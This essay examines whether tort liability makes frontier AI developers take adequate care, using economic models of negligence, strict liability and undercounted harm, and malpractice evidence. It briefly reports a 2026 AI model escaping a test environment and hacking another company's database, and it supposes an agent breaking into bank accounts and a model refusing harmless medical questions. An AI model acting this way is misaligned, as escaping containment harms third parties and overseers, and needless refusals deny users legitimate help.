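# Does Liability Make Companies Safer When They Underestimate the Risk?

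## How liability is meant to make companies careful

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay people one has wrongfully injured, and victims enforce it by suing. Its most obvious purpose is to compensate victims, but it also gives companies a reason to prevent harm they would have to pay for. The strength of that incentive depends on how much managers expect the company to pay when they decide what to spend on safety. If they believe that an accident is very unlikely, or that the company will never have to pay for one, the threat of a lawsuit may do little to make them more careful.

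This matters a good deal for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the US rules that bind them before any harm occurs "anemic". Tort law covers risky conduct even if no legislature has acted, so for now it makes up much of the law that governs these companies.

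### The legal terms

Most American tort law is state law, and judges made most of it case by case. Its most common form is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that it was the sort of result the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

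Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Products liability, which applies to companies that sell defective products, is also called strict liability because the victim has to show a defect but not carelessness. The label is only partly accurate, because one common test for a defective design weighs the product's risks against its usefulness, and Ramakrishnan notes that this comes close to testing whether the maker was negligent.

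A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. Someone with $3,000 of damaged property would receive $3,000, plus a sum for any pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved especially badly, the court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Some states cap what a court may award.

All of this is ex post liability, which means a company has to pay after harm has happened. Ex ante rules apply before any harm, and include safety standards, inspections and licences that a company must obtain before it may start. The two interact. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations does not normally protect a company from being sued.

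### The model of care

The economic argument for liability fits in one line. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm an accident does. Society bears the cost of care and, on average, p(x) times H in accident losses. The best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)H

Below that level, another dollar of care saves more than a dollar of expected harm. Above it, another dollar saves less.

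If the company is strictly liable and always pays H in full, its expected costs are x + p(x)H. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so a company that considers only its own costs chooses the socially best level of care. A negligence rule leads to the same result if courts set the standard of reasonable care at that level. A company that meets the standard pays only for care, and spending more would give it no further protection. If it spends less, it is liable for all the harm from any accident, which raises its expected costs by more than it saves on care. In his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell, the Harvard economist who developed much of this theory, credits both results to John Prather Brown's 1973 work.

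Ramakrishnan illustrates the size of the incentive with a developer that has $5 billion in total assets and faces a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. Ramakrishnan also supplies the costs and probabilities, and the expected totals are calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost of care | Risk of catastrophe | Expected total if the developer pays in full | Expected total if it can lose only $5 billion |
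|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A developer that expects to pay in full buys the comprehensive regime without hesitation. (The last column belongs to a less happy case, discussed below.)

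Under strict liability a court needs to measure only the harm, but under negligence it must also work out what the best level of care would have been and find out what the company did. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any care the court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. The equivalent at an AI company might be how hard the staff looked for a dangerous behaviour before they signed off a test. Strict liability gives the company a reason to make this effort too, because the company pays for the accident whatever the court can see. Gabriel Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence requires developers only to follow well-established safety practices, whereas a strictly liable developer gains by inventing better ones.

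### Care and activity

A company decides how much care to take in a risky activity and how much of the activity to do, if any, just as a driver decides how slowly to drive and how often. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect the second choice. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care pays for its precautions but, unlike under strict liability, does not pay for the accidents that still happen. Other people bear that cost, so the company does too much of the activity.

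In the example above, a release under the comprehensive regime costs the developer $200 million in care and leaves another $200 million of expected harm. Leaving aside benefits to anyone else, the release is worthwhile only if it brings in more than $400 million. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full would use the same threshold, but one that expects a court to find it careful would release for anything above $200 million.

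Scholars disagree about how far this applies to AI. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's argument, in a 2026 manuscript, that negligence law does not cover the decision to build a dangerous system if no known precaution would have made it safe. Ramakrishnan responds that a court can treat the release itself as careless. Pennsylvania's highest court did this in 2014, when it held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That seems a good answer for a release that looks obviously reckless. It is less clear that a jury would fault a developer that did all the usual tests for one more moderately risky release, which is the case the economic argument mostly addresses.

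Strict liability may also make a developer too cautious, because it pays for all the harm its model does while much of the benefit goes to other people. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that people ask about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is desirable. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to make the model refuse that question, and that a subsidy fine-grained enough to fix this would be very hard to run.

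### What has to go right

The model assumes that the company pays the full cost of the harm, H, whenever the harm happens. In practice, someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the company, a victim has to sue, the court has to award the full loss, and the company must have the money to pay. Its managers must also have foreseen all this when they set the safety budget. Failures at these steps compound. If victims sue for only half of the harm and recover half of what they lost, the company pays for a quarter of it. A company that counts only a share of the harm will tend to spend too little on safety.

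Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. The developer is often better placed to know, but the prospect of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look too closely, because a record of known risks can help plaintiffs prove their case and can lead to punitive damages. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to show which model the attacker used.

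Even after suing the right developer, a negligence plaintiff must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If the developer skipped some tests, the plaintiff has to show that those tests would have led it to withhold or fix the model, which is hard when nobody fully understands why the model behaved as it did. Ramakrishnan thinks this obstacle is smaller than it looks. Judges have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would make a whole class of deserving plaintiffs lose. For example, they have presumed that a person who received no warning would have heeded one.

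Victims may not be able to sue or win the full amount of their losses. A lawsuit may be impractical when a harm is spread thinly over many victims or several jurisdictions. Some harms, such as interference in an election, are not injuries that tort law recognises. Judges have also restricted liability for very large losses, reasoning that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. Most viable claims settle, and a final judgment can take years or even decades. The threat of a long and expensive case can still influence a company's behaviour, so delay does not always favour the company.

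**Ability to pay.** The last column of the table is for a developer with $5 billion, which would lose all of it whether the catastrophe cost $200 billion or ten times as much. The developer's own expected costs are lowest under the basic regime, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. Economists call a company judgment-proof when its assets and insurance would not cover the damages it owed.

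Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation, because a developer that takes more care may escape liability. In his own example, this holds only if the care a court requires is not too expensive. If a developer were sure that the advanced regime would satisfy a court, it would pay $50 million for it rather than stay with the basic regime, which has an expected cost of $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Weil's remedy is to charge developers punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

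The last condition is that managers foresee the liability. Weil writes that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" shapes decisions. A court can get everything right after an accident and still have had no effect on the company's earlier decisions if its managers were confident that no accident would happen. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the keenest developers may be those that most underestimate the danger.

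### What US law asks of AI developers today

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. His 2024 article with van der Merwe and Anderljung outlines how it might apply to them in three situations.

The first is careless development. For example, researchers testing a model might prompt it to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. This was hypothetical in 2024, but in July 2026 an OpenAI model did escape from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. Negligence can cover such a case because the duty of care does not depend on a sale, but products liability probably cannot because the developer had not put the model on the market.

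A released model may also misbehave in ways that neither the user nor the developer intended. For example, a user might tell it to make money, and it might break into bank accounts. It is unclear what the victim must then prove about the developer's conduct. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a flagrant malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, but courts have not yet adopted that as a general rule for AI. Negligence law also seldom covers purely financial loss or emotional distress, so a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent might have no negligence claim against the developer.

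Liability is perhaps least settled when other people misuse a model, for example when a developer releases one without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to do damage he could not have done otherwise. Courts generally ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and the industry's public warnings make it harder for a developer to argue that it was not. But states have differed widely over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and they could differ as much over AI. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff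 argues the First Amendment does not protect the company.

It is unclear whether stricter forms of liability apply. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot is a product, and the parties later agreed to settle. No state court has clearly resolved whether software in general is a product. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) favours products liability because it focuses on defects in the system rather than on the developer's practices, which are often opaque. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities seems less likely to apply. Courts usually require that the activity be uncommon as well as dangerous, though Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, considers the requirement that it be uncommon an error. As more companies build models with dangerous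 capabilities, developers will find it easier to argue that the activity is common.

Legislatures have begun to settle some questions about AI liability. California, for instance, no longer lets a defendant escape liability by pleading that the AI acted autonomously. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, announced a project in 2024 called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers bodily injury and property damage. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting with Ramakrishnan, said at the outset that there were too few decided cases to summarise. A draft was still under discussion in June 2026.

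Weil wants liability to be central to AI governance, with other measures filling the gaps, because it makes developers bear the risks they create. Van der Merwe and colleagues would give liability a "subsidiary" role alongside regulation. They argue that the largest harms exceed what any developer could pay, and that the incentive to be careful depends on the developer's own judgement of the danger.

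## What changes when a company counts only part of the harm

Managers who expect an accident to cost their company half of what it costs everyone together will set the safety budget as though the accident were half as harmful. The fraction of the expected harm that enters their decision is the counted share, m. A strictly liable company then minimises

x + m·p(x)H

where x is still its spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and H the harm. Its own costs match society's only when m is 1.

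### Why companies count less than the full harm

Several things can lower the counted share, m. Managers may underestimate the chance of an accident. If they put the risk at 1% when it is really 2%, that alone halves the share they count. They may expect that some victims won't sue or that some courts will find for the company, and so multiply the harm by the chance that the company will be held liable. They may also discount a payment that comes long after the harm. At 10% a year, a payment made five years after the harm counts for 62% of its face value, unless the court adds interest. The wait before the accident doesn't change m, because it delays the victims' loss as much as the company's. Finally, managers may ignore any harm beyond what the company could pay for, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

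Each of these gives a fraction, and the counted share is their product:

m = (believed risk ÷ true risk) × (chance of liability) × (discount for delay) × (share of the harm the company can pay)

Underestimating the risk is the only one of these discounts that has to be a mistake. The other fractions can be accurate forecasts, and a rational company would discount by them too. As an illustration, suppose a company judges the risk correctly, sees a 50% chance of liability, expects to pay after five years (a discount factor of 0.62) and can cover 65% of the harm. Its counted share, m, is 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.65, or about 0.2. If its managers also think the accident is half as likely as it is, m falls to 0.1.

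The belief fraction can also be zero or greater than 1. *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a textbook chapter by Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen, notes that some people treat a rare accident as impossible and take no precautions, while others exaggerate rare dangers that get vivid publicity, such as nuclear accidents. People who exaggerate a danger may spend too much on care.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists several pressures that might affect frontier AI developers' safety budgets, and m captures only some of them. It captures the prospect of a government bailout, because the company expects someone else to pay part of the bill. It doesn't capture a race for market share, which makes each month of testing more expensive and so raises the cost of care without changing the harm the company counts.

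Treating the four fractions as one number also hides a difference between them. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) criticizes economists for using the two terms in its title as synonyms, because escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay usually affect prevention differently. Suppose a precaution would shrink a $10 billion accident to $6 billion. A company that escapes half of all lawsuits would save $2 billion on average, but a company with only $5 billion would save nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it. The calculations below avoid this complication by fixing the size of the accident, so that care changes only its probability.

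### Care under strict liability

To put numbers on the effect of m, we need a formula for how care reduces risk. A convenient one is

p(x) = p0·e^(−kx)

where p0 is the risk if the company takes no care and k measures how well care works. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. If k is 0.02 per $1 million, then $35 million of care halves the risk, and another $35 million halves it again.

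A company keeps spending until one more dollar of care saves it only one dollar of counted liability. A small increase in care lowers the risk at a rate of k·p(x), so the saving per dollar is k·m·p(x)H. Setting this equal to 1 gives the risk that remains:

p(x) = 1/(kmH)

Halving m therefore doubles the risk. The initial risk, p0, does not appear in this result, because a company that starts with a more dangerous product spends more until it reaches the same point. The spending that gets it there is

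x = (1/k)·ln(k·m·p0·H)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This falls to zero when m reaches 1/(k·p0·H). At that point even the first dollar of care saves the company no more than a dollar.

Now suppose that p0 is 10%, H is $10 billion and k is 0.02 per $1 million.

| Counted share (m) | Spending on care | Risk of accident | Total cost as the company counts it | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
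| 1 | $150 million | 0.5% | $200 million | $200 million |
| 0.5 | $115 million | 1% | $165 million | $215 million |
| 0.1 | $35 million | 5% | $85 million | $535 million |
| 0.05 | $0 | 10% | $50 million | $1,000 million |

For any m below 0.05, the company still spends nothing and the risk stays at 10%.

A company that counts half of the harm adds only $15 million to society's total losses, because the care it leaves out would have prevented harm worth little more than the care cost. A company that counts a tenth adds $335 million. In this example, moderate misjudgement seems tolerable, and the serious problem is a company that counts a tenth of the harm or less.

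Counting only part of the harm can also lead a company to sell a product that costs society more than it is worth. Suppose a product would earn $100 million before the costs in the table and bring no benefit to anyone else. A company with m = 0.1 expects to pay $85 million for care and liability, so it goes ahead, although the product costs society $535 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

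Shavell proved a general version of these results for injurers who cannot pay in full. Under strict liability, they take no care if their assets are below a certain level, and above that level they take more care the more they own. In the example, a company with less than $500 million to lose spends nothing on safety, however large the accident might be.

Whenever care has diminishing returns, a company with a lower m will spend less on care, or at least no more. The size of the effect on risk depends on the formula. Halving m exactly doubles the remaining risk only when the formula is exponential. If the risk fell as p0/(1 + ax) instead, where a measures how well care works, halving m would raise the remaining risk by about 41%.

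A company that counts only part of the harm may still take some care. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, assumes that the first small precautions cost almost nothing. Under that assumption, a company takes some precautions as long as it counts any of the harm. Ramakrishnan's developer could pay only 2.5% of the damage from a catastrophe, but it still bought the basic safety regime because that halved the risk for $10 million.

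### Why a negligence standard holds up longer

Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. Suppose courts set the standard at $150 million, the best level for society, and a company has a counted share of 0.5. If it ignores the standard, it will spend $115 million on care and count another $50 million in expected liability, for a total of $165 million. Meeting the standard costs $150 million, so the company complies, and the risk is 0.5%, compared with 1% under strict liability.

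To find where this breaks down, note that a company that ignores the standard always stops spending when its counted liability has fallen to 1/k, which is $50 million here. Add its spending on care, subtract the cost of meeting the standard, and the extra cost of ignoring the standard comes to

(1/k)·(1 + ln m)

This is positive as long as m is above 1/e, or about 0.37. Just below that level, the company cuts its spending on care from $150 million to $100 million, and the risk jumps from 0.5% to 1.4%. At lower values of m, it behaves as it would under strict liability. The 0.37 threshold also depends on the formula for risk. If the risk fell as p0/(1 + ax), the company would meet the standard until m fell to 0.25.

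A company that counts only part of the harm can keep meeting the standard because its liability jumps as soon as it falls short. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes sanctions, which suddenly raise costs for anyone who crosses into forbidden behaviour, from prices, which involve no such jump. Strict liability works like a price, so a company that underestimates it takes slightly less care. A company that underestimates a sanction by the same proportion may still find it well worth avoiding. Living Economics' short summary of the article concludes that choosing the right standard may matter more than the size of the penalty.

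In *Tort Damages*, Arlen (1998) credits Cooter with showing that negligence can produce proper care even if courts award less than the full harm. Shavell found a similar pattern for companies short of money, which start to meet the negligence standard at asset levels where strict liability would still leave them taking too little care. If inability to pay were the only problem in the example, a company would need about $3.7 billion in assets to have a reason to comply, well short of the $10 billion at stake.

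Because the fractions in m multiply, a company can reach the threshold of 0.37 even when no single fraction is that low. If each of the four is 0.78, the company is at the threshold. The rational company described earlier, with a counted share of 0.2, would ignore the standard without being overconfident.

The jump may also be smaller than it looks. Arlen reports an objection from Grady and Kahan about causation. Suppose a company spends $140 million, $10 million short of the standard. Its risk is about 0.61%, compared with 0.5% if it had complied, so the missing care would account for fewer than one in five of its accidents. If courts could identify those accidents and excused the company from paying for the others, liability would rise only gradually as care fell below the standard. Any company with m below 1 would then choose the same care as under strict liability. Ramakrishnan describes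 judges' readiness to relax the proof of causation. That readiness helps to preserve the jump, so it affects deterrence as well as compensation.

Cooter and Ulen also point out that courts judge the care a defendant actually took rather than the care it meant to take. A driver who occasionally speeds up by accident therefore has a reason to aim below the speed limit, and a company that cannot fully control the quality of its safety work has a similar reason to aim above the legal standard. An overconfident company would presumably leave itself a smaller margin.

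Other work looks directly at beliefs about risk, including Eric Posner's *Probability Errors* (2004). Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (2007) studies an injurer who is unsure of the odds. An optimistic injurer generally takes less care as this uncertainty grows. Neither liability rule is efficient in general, but Teitelbaum finds negligence more robust. Chakravarty and Kelsey's *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (2016) also concludes that negligence is likely to do better when the probabilities are unknown, as they often are in environmental accidents.

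Mondello (2013), in *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, models injurers who are uncertain about the cost of a major harm and reaches a different result. If the court and the regulator agree, injurers take the same level of care under both rules, but never the best level. The advantage of negligence therefore seems to depend partly on what companies are uncertain about.

Franzoni gives probably the simplest explanation for negligence's advantage. Under strict liability, a company's precautions depend mainly on its own estimate of the risk, whereas under negligence they depend on the estimate used to set the legal standard. Franzoni thinks that estimate should be the potential victims'. Negligence protects society from a company's overconfidence only if whoever sets the standard understands the danger better than the company does, which is far from certain for a new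 technology.

### Overconfidence about safeguards

In the cases so far, the company underestimates the risk by the same proportion however much it spends on safeguards. But a company may understand how dangerous its product would be without safeguards and still overestimate how well they work. Franzoni distinguishes these errors, calling an injurer "risk-optimistic" if it thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, and "precaution-optimistic" if it thinks precautions are more effective than the victim does.

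A strictly liable company that would pay in full might know that the initial risk is 10% but think that k is 0.04 when it is really 0.02. It would then spend $92 million on care and believe that the remaining risk is 0.25%, when the true risk is 1.6%. At that level of spending, it would count less than a sixth of the expected harm, although it counted all of it before buying any safeguards. The error grows as the company spends more, so no single value of m can describe it.

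A negligence standard works poorly when a company makes this error. The company thinks it can spend $92 million instead of the $150 million the standard requires and face only $25 million in expected liability. The total of $117 million is less than the cost of complying, so it does not comply. In the example, a company will ignore the standard if it overstates k by about 46%, whereas it would have to underestimate the risk itself by almost two thirds to do the same. This is worrying for any industry whose managers know that their product is dangerous but have great faith in their own engineers.

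The same overconfidence can also make a company more careful. If an accident would do only $500 million of harm, a company with accurate beliefs would spend nothing on safeguards, because they would not be worth their cost. A company that thinks safeguards work twice as well as they do would spend $17 million. With these numbers, the effect reverses above $1 billion of harm, where the overconfident company spends too little because it decides too early that it has done enough.

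### Multiplying the damages

If a company counts only a fraction m of the harm, courts could in principle charge it 1/m times the harm. The company would then minimise

x + m·p(x)·(H/m)

which is x + p(x)H again. It would choose the right level of care, and this result does not depend on the exponential formula.

The idea of raising a penalty to make up for the chance of escaping it is at least as old as Jeremy Bentham. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply it to companies that may escape liability. If a company pays for only one in four of the accidents it causes, it should pay four times the harm when a court does hold it liable. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

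Franzoni extends the argument to beliefs. If a company thinks an accident less likely than its potential victims do, he favours strict liability with damages greater than the harm. If only the company's belief lowers m, applying his condition for the best level of damages to the exponential formula also gives H/m. However, his reasoning is partly about insurance. Victims who think an accident likely highly value a promise of large damages, while a company that thinks it unlikely expects to pay little for making that promise.

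Franzoni also assumes that both sides' beliefs are reasonable given the evidence, which helps explain why he prefers strict liability for optimistic companies while Teitelbaum leans towards negligence. He warns that very large damages could push a company into precautions too expensive to justify even on the most optimistic view of their effectiveness.

A damages multiplier does not change the incentives of a company that already cannot pay what it would owe. It also does not influence managers who are certain that no accident will happen, because they expect to owe nothing however large the multiplier is.

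Under strict liability, no single damages multiplier suits every company, even among those that could pay. Suppose an accurate company counts all of the harm and an overconfident one counts only a tenth. If courts multiply damages by ten, the overconfident company spends the right amount on safety, $150 million, but the accurate one spends $265 million and expects to pay another $50 million in damages. This puts the accurate company at a disadvantage, because it will drop any product worth less than $315 million to it, while the overconfident company will launch anything worth more than $200 million.

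If the two types of company are equally common and only their care matters, the best compromise in this example is to multiply damages by 5.5. The accurate company then spends $235 million and the overconfident one $120 million. To do better, a court would have to know what each company's managers believed before the accident, and the managers would have a reason to misreport it.

Overconfidence about safeguards makes the calculation even harder. The company that thinks k is twice its true value would spend $150 million only if it were liable for ten times the harm. A court that divided the true risk of 1.6% by the company's estimate of 0.25% would multiply the harm by only about six, which is too little.

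Multiplied damages work much better with a negligence standard. Courts only need to make complying cheaper than falling short, and companies that comply never pay the multiplied damages. If courts multiplied damages by four, every company that had a counted share above about 0.09 and could pay the larger award would spend $150 million, including the one with accurate beliefs. The same is true of the company that thinks its safeguards work twice as well as they do. Chakravarty and Kelsey also propose combining negligence with punitive damages when the risks are unknown. Courts must still set the right standard and observe whether the company met it. If the standard is vague, a large multiplier may lead companies with accurate beliefs to spend far too much.

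American law limits how far courts can raise damages to correct for this. According to Calandrillo (2012), the Supreme Court uses ten times compensatory damages as a ceiling on punitive awards, which he thinks "makes zero sense" economically. Under strict liability, a company that counts a twentieth of the harm would have to pay twenty times the harm, far above that limit. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, a survey of the field, finds that the Court has almost entirely replaced deterrence with retribution as the rationale for these awards, although states keep some freedom to set their own goals.

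Courts also require egregious behaviour before they award punitive damages, and the clearest cases involve managers who knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. Calandrillo would drop this requirement where a company might have escaped liability. Correcting for overconfidence would require a bigger change, because courts would apply the largest multiplier to managers who sincerely believed their product was safe.

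## Evidence from doctors and drivers

In the models above, people who expect to pay for accidents try harder to prevent them. This assumption is hard to test. Comparing states proves little, because a state with strict liability laws and few accidents may simply have better hospitals or safer roads.

Researchers usually compare the change in accidents in a state that changed its law with the change over the same years in states that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state limits malpractice awards, and preventable injuries in its hospitals rise from 10 to 13 per 1,000 patients, while in other states they rise from 10 to 11. The estimated effect of the limit is the difference between the two increases, or 2 extra injuries per 1,000 patients. The method removes any fixed difference between the states and any trend they share. The estimate can be wrong if something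 else that affects injuries changed in the first state at about the same time, or if legislators acted because injuries there were already rising or falling at a different rate than elsewhere.

Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, gathered the main reviews of this research. They found no conclusive evidence either way on whether liability deters harm, except in one field, the liability of company directors to shareholders. They concluded that "we do not know". Among the other fields, the studies of doctors and drivers are the most developed, and they are more informative than that conclusion suggests.

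### Caps on malpractice awards

Many American states cap non-economic damages, which compensate victims for pain and suffering. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) reports that these damages make up more than half of a typical malpractice award, so a cap can substantially reduce a doctor's potential liability. If liability makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

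Van Rooij and Brownlee draw on a 2019 review by Agarwal, Gupta and Gupta that covers eight studies of these caps and the quality of care. Six found no effect. A seventh found fewer deaths among patients aged 45 to 65 and no change among older ones. The eighth found that care got worse, although Van Rooij and Brownlee report that it found an improvement.

That study, Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2006), used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and estimated that caps on non-economic damages raised preventable complications of labour, such as excessive bleeding, by 6%. Complications that a doctor can hardly prevent, such as breech births, did not change, which suggests that the doctors' care caused the increase. Caps also raised the rate of caesarean sections by about 5%, which is surprising if doctors perform them mainly for fear of lawsuits. A possible reason is that the fee for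 a caesarean is roughly double that for a normal delivery, and the operation has risks of its own, so a doctor who worries less about being sued may be readier to perform one.

The result for complications weakens when Currie and MacLeod leave out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. They also found no effect on newborns' health scores. Most other studies of caps and births have found little effect on complications or infant deaths.

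Their firmest result comes from a different reform, which restricted the traditional rule that a victim of several defendants can collect all the damages from any one of them, even one who was only slightly to blame. In states that adopted the reform, preventable complications fell by 13%. Currie and MacLeod think that doctors took more care because their liability now depended more on their own conduct. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, count the same result as evidence against deterrence, because the reform reduces what defendants can owe. Currie and MacLeod's reading fits the economic theory better, because a doctor who must pay for a colleague's mistakes cannot avoid that extra liability by being careful.

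Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, which measured liability by caps, insurance premiums, the number of claims and several other indicators. Some of the studies appear in more than one row of this table.

| What the studies measured | Studies | No evidence that liability helps | At least some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and outcomes in childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
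| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as surgical complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even the studies in the last column mostly offer weak support. One tested 56 statistical models of birth outcomes and found a significant benefit from liability in two of them.

The main exception is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which uses hospital discharge records from 31 states for 1999 to 2010. Five states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) adopted caps on non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005, and the other 26 served as the comparison. Zabinski and Black tracked 22 indicators of patient safety, including accidental punctures and surgical wounds that reopen. They also pooled the indicators, because each of these events is rare.

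After the caps, preventable injuries rose by about 16% relative to the comparison states, and malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. Both figures come from a summary of the study in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), which argues for raising or abolishing California's cap. Jack Needleman, a health policy professor, considers the study the most likely to detect any deterrence because it covers so many patients and kinds of injury.

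The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early version of the study for the online journal Jotwell in 2015, notes that the decline in safety was gradual and did not show up in deaths. This may explain why other researchers found no decline, since earlier studies had concentrated on deaths and on the period just after a reform. By Mello and colleagues' count, the increase in non-fatal injuries outside childbirth was statistically significant in 62 of the 93 models that Zabinski and Black tested. No model of deaths that pooled the states showed a significant increase.

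The study's injury counts come from billing records, which miss many injuries. Only five states adopted caps, all within about three years, and Zabinski and Black concede that some other change in health care or regulation there could be the real cause. The results were similar across states and types of injury, which makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule out another shared cause.

If the estimates are right, doctors responded less than the simple model predicts. Payouts fell by 31% while injuries rose by 16%, so the average payout per injury fell by about 40%. For a strictly liable company that cares only about cost, that cut would raise the risk by 68% under the exponential formula used earlier, and by 30% under the alternative formula. The comparison is rough, since doctors are liable only for negligence. They also have professional and moral reasons to avoid hurting patients,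 which remain when a legislature caps damages.

### Changing the standard of care

Frakes and Jena tested two kinds of reform. The first was a cap on damages. They used national hospital surveys from the late 1970s to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008 to measure deaths in hospital from selected conditions, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. Caps had small and statistically insignificant effects on all of them. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they calculated that having no cap was unlikely to reduce hospital deaths by more than 2%, so this null result is fairly precise, unlike most in this field.

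The second reform changed which doctors the law compared a doctor with. Courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors customarily do. Courts in many states once considered only doctors in the same area, so a doctor in a region with poor care had to meet only a poor standard. Roughly 16 states switched to a national standard during the years that Frakes and Jena studied. The switch raised the legal standard in some regions and lowered it in others.

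The quality of care rose substantially towards the standard where the standard went up, but did not fall where it went down. Frakes and Jena compare a national standard to a lower speed limit, and a damage cap to a smaller fine for speeding. They think caps do little because most doctors already follow the custom by which courts judge them, so the size of the penalty hardly matters to them.

This fits the theory of negligence set out earlier, including Cooter's view that the standard may matter more than the penalty. But doctors in poorly performing regions could copy methods that other doctors already used. In a new industry, courts may have no better practice elsewhere to use as the standard.

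### Patients who cannot sue

American military hospitals offer a more drastic test, because active-duty personnel treated there cannot sue for malpractice. Their family members at the same hospitals can sue, as can any patient treated at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares these groups. People who choose a military hospital may differ from those who go elsewhere, so the study uses the closure of base hospitals, which changed where patients got care for reasons unrelated to their health.

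They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So doctors did respond to liability, but seemingly with extra tests and treatment that did not make patients better off, a practice called defensive medicine. The AI developer in Ramakrishnan's example, which trains its model to refuse harmless medical questions, would be doing something similar.

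Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reach much the same conclusion about caps in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of more than 100 pieces of evidence. Caps on non-economic damages generally reduced the risk of malpractice claims and total spending on health care, increased the supply of doctors and did not make patients' outcomes worse. They infer that some of the earlier services had been defensive, since patients received fewer services and did no worse. A grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association supported the work, and hospitals have an interest in the answer.

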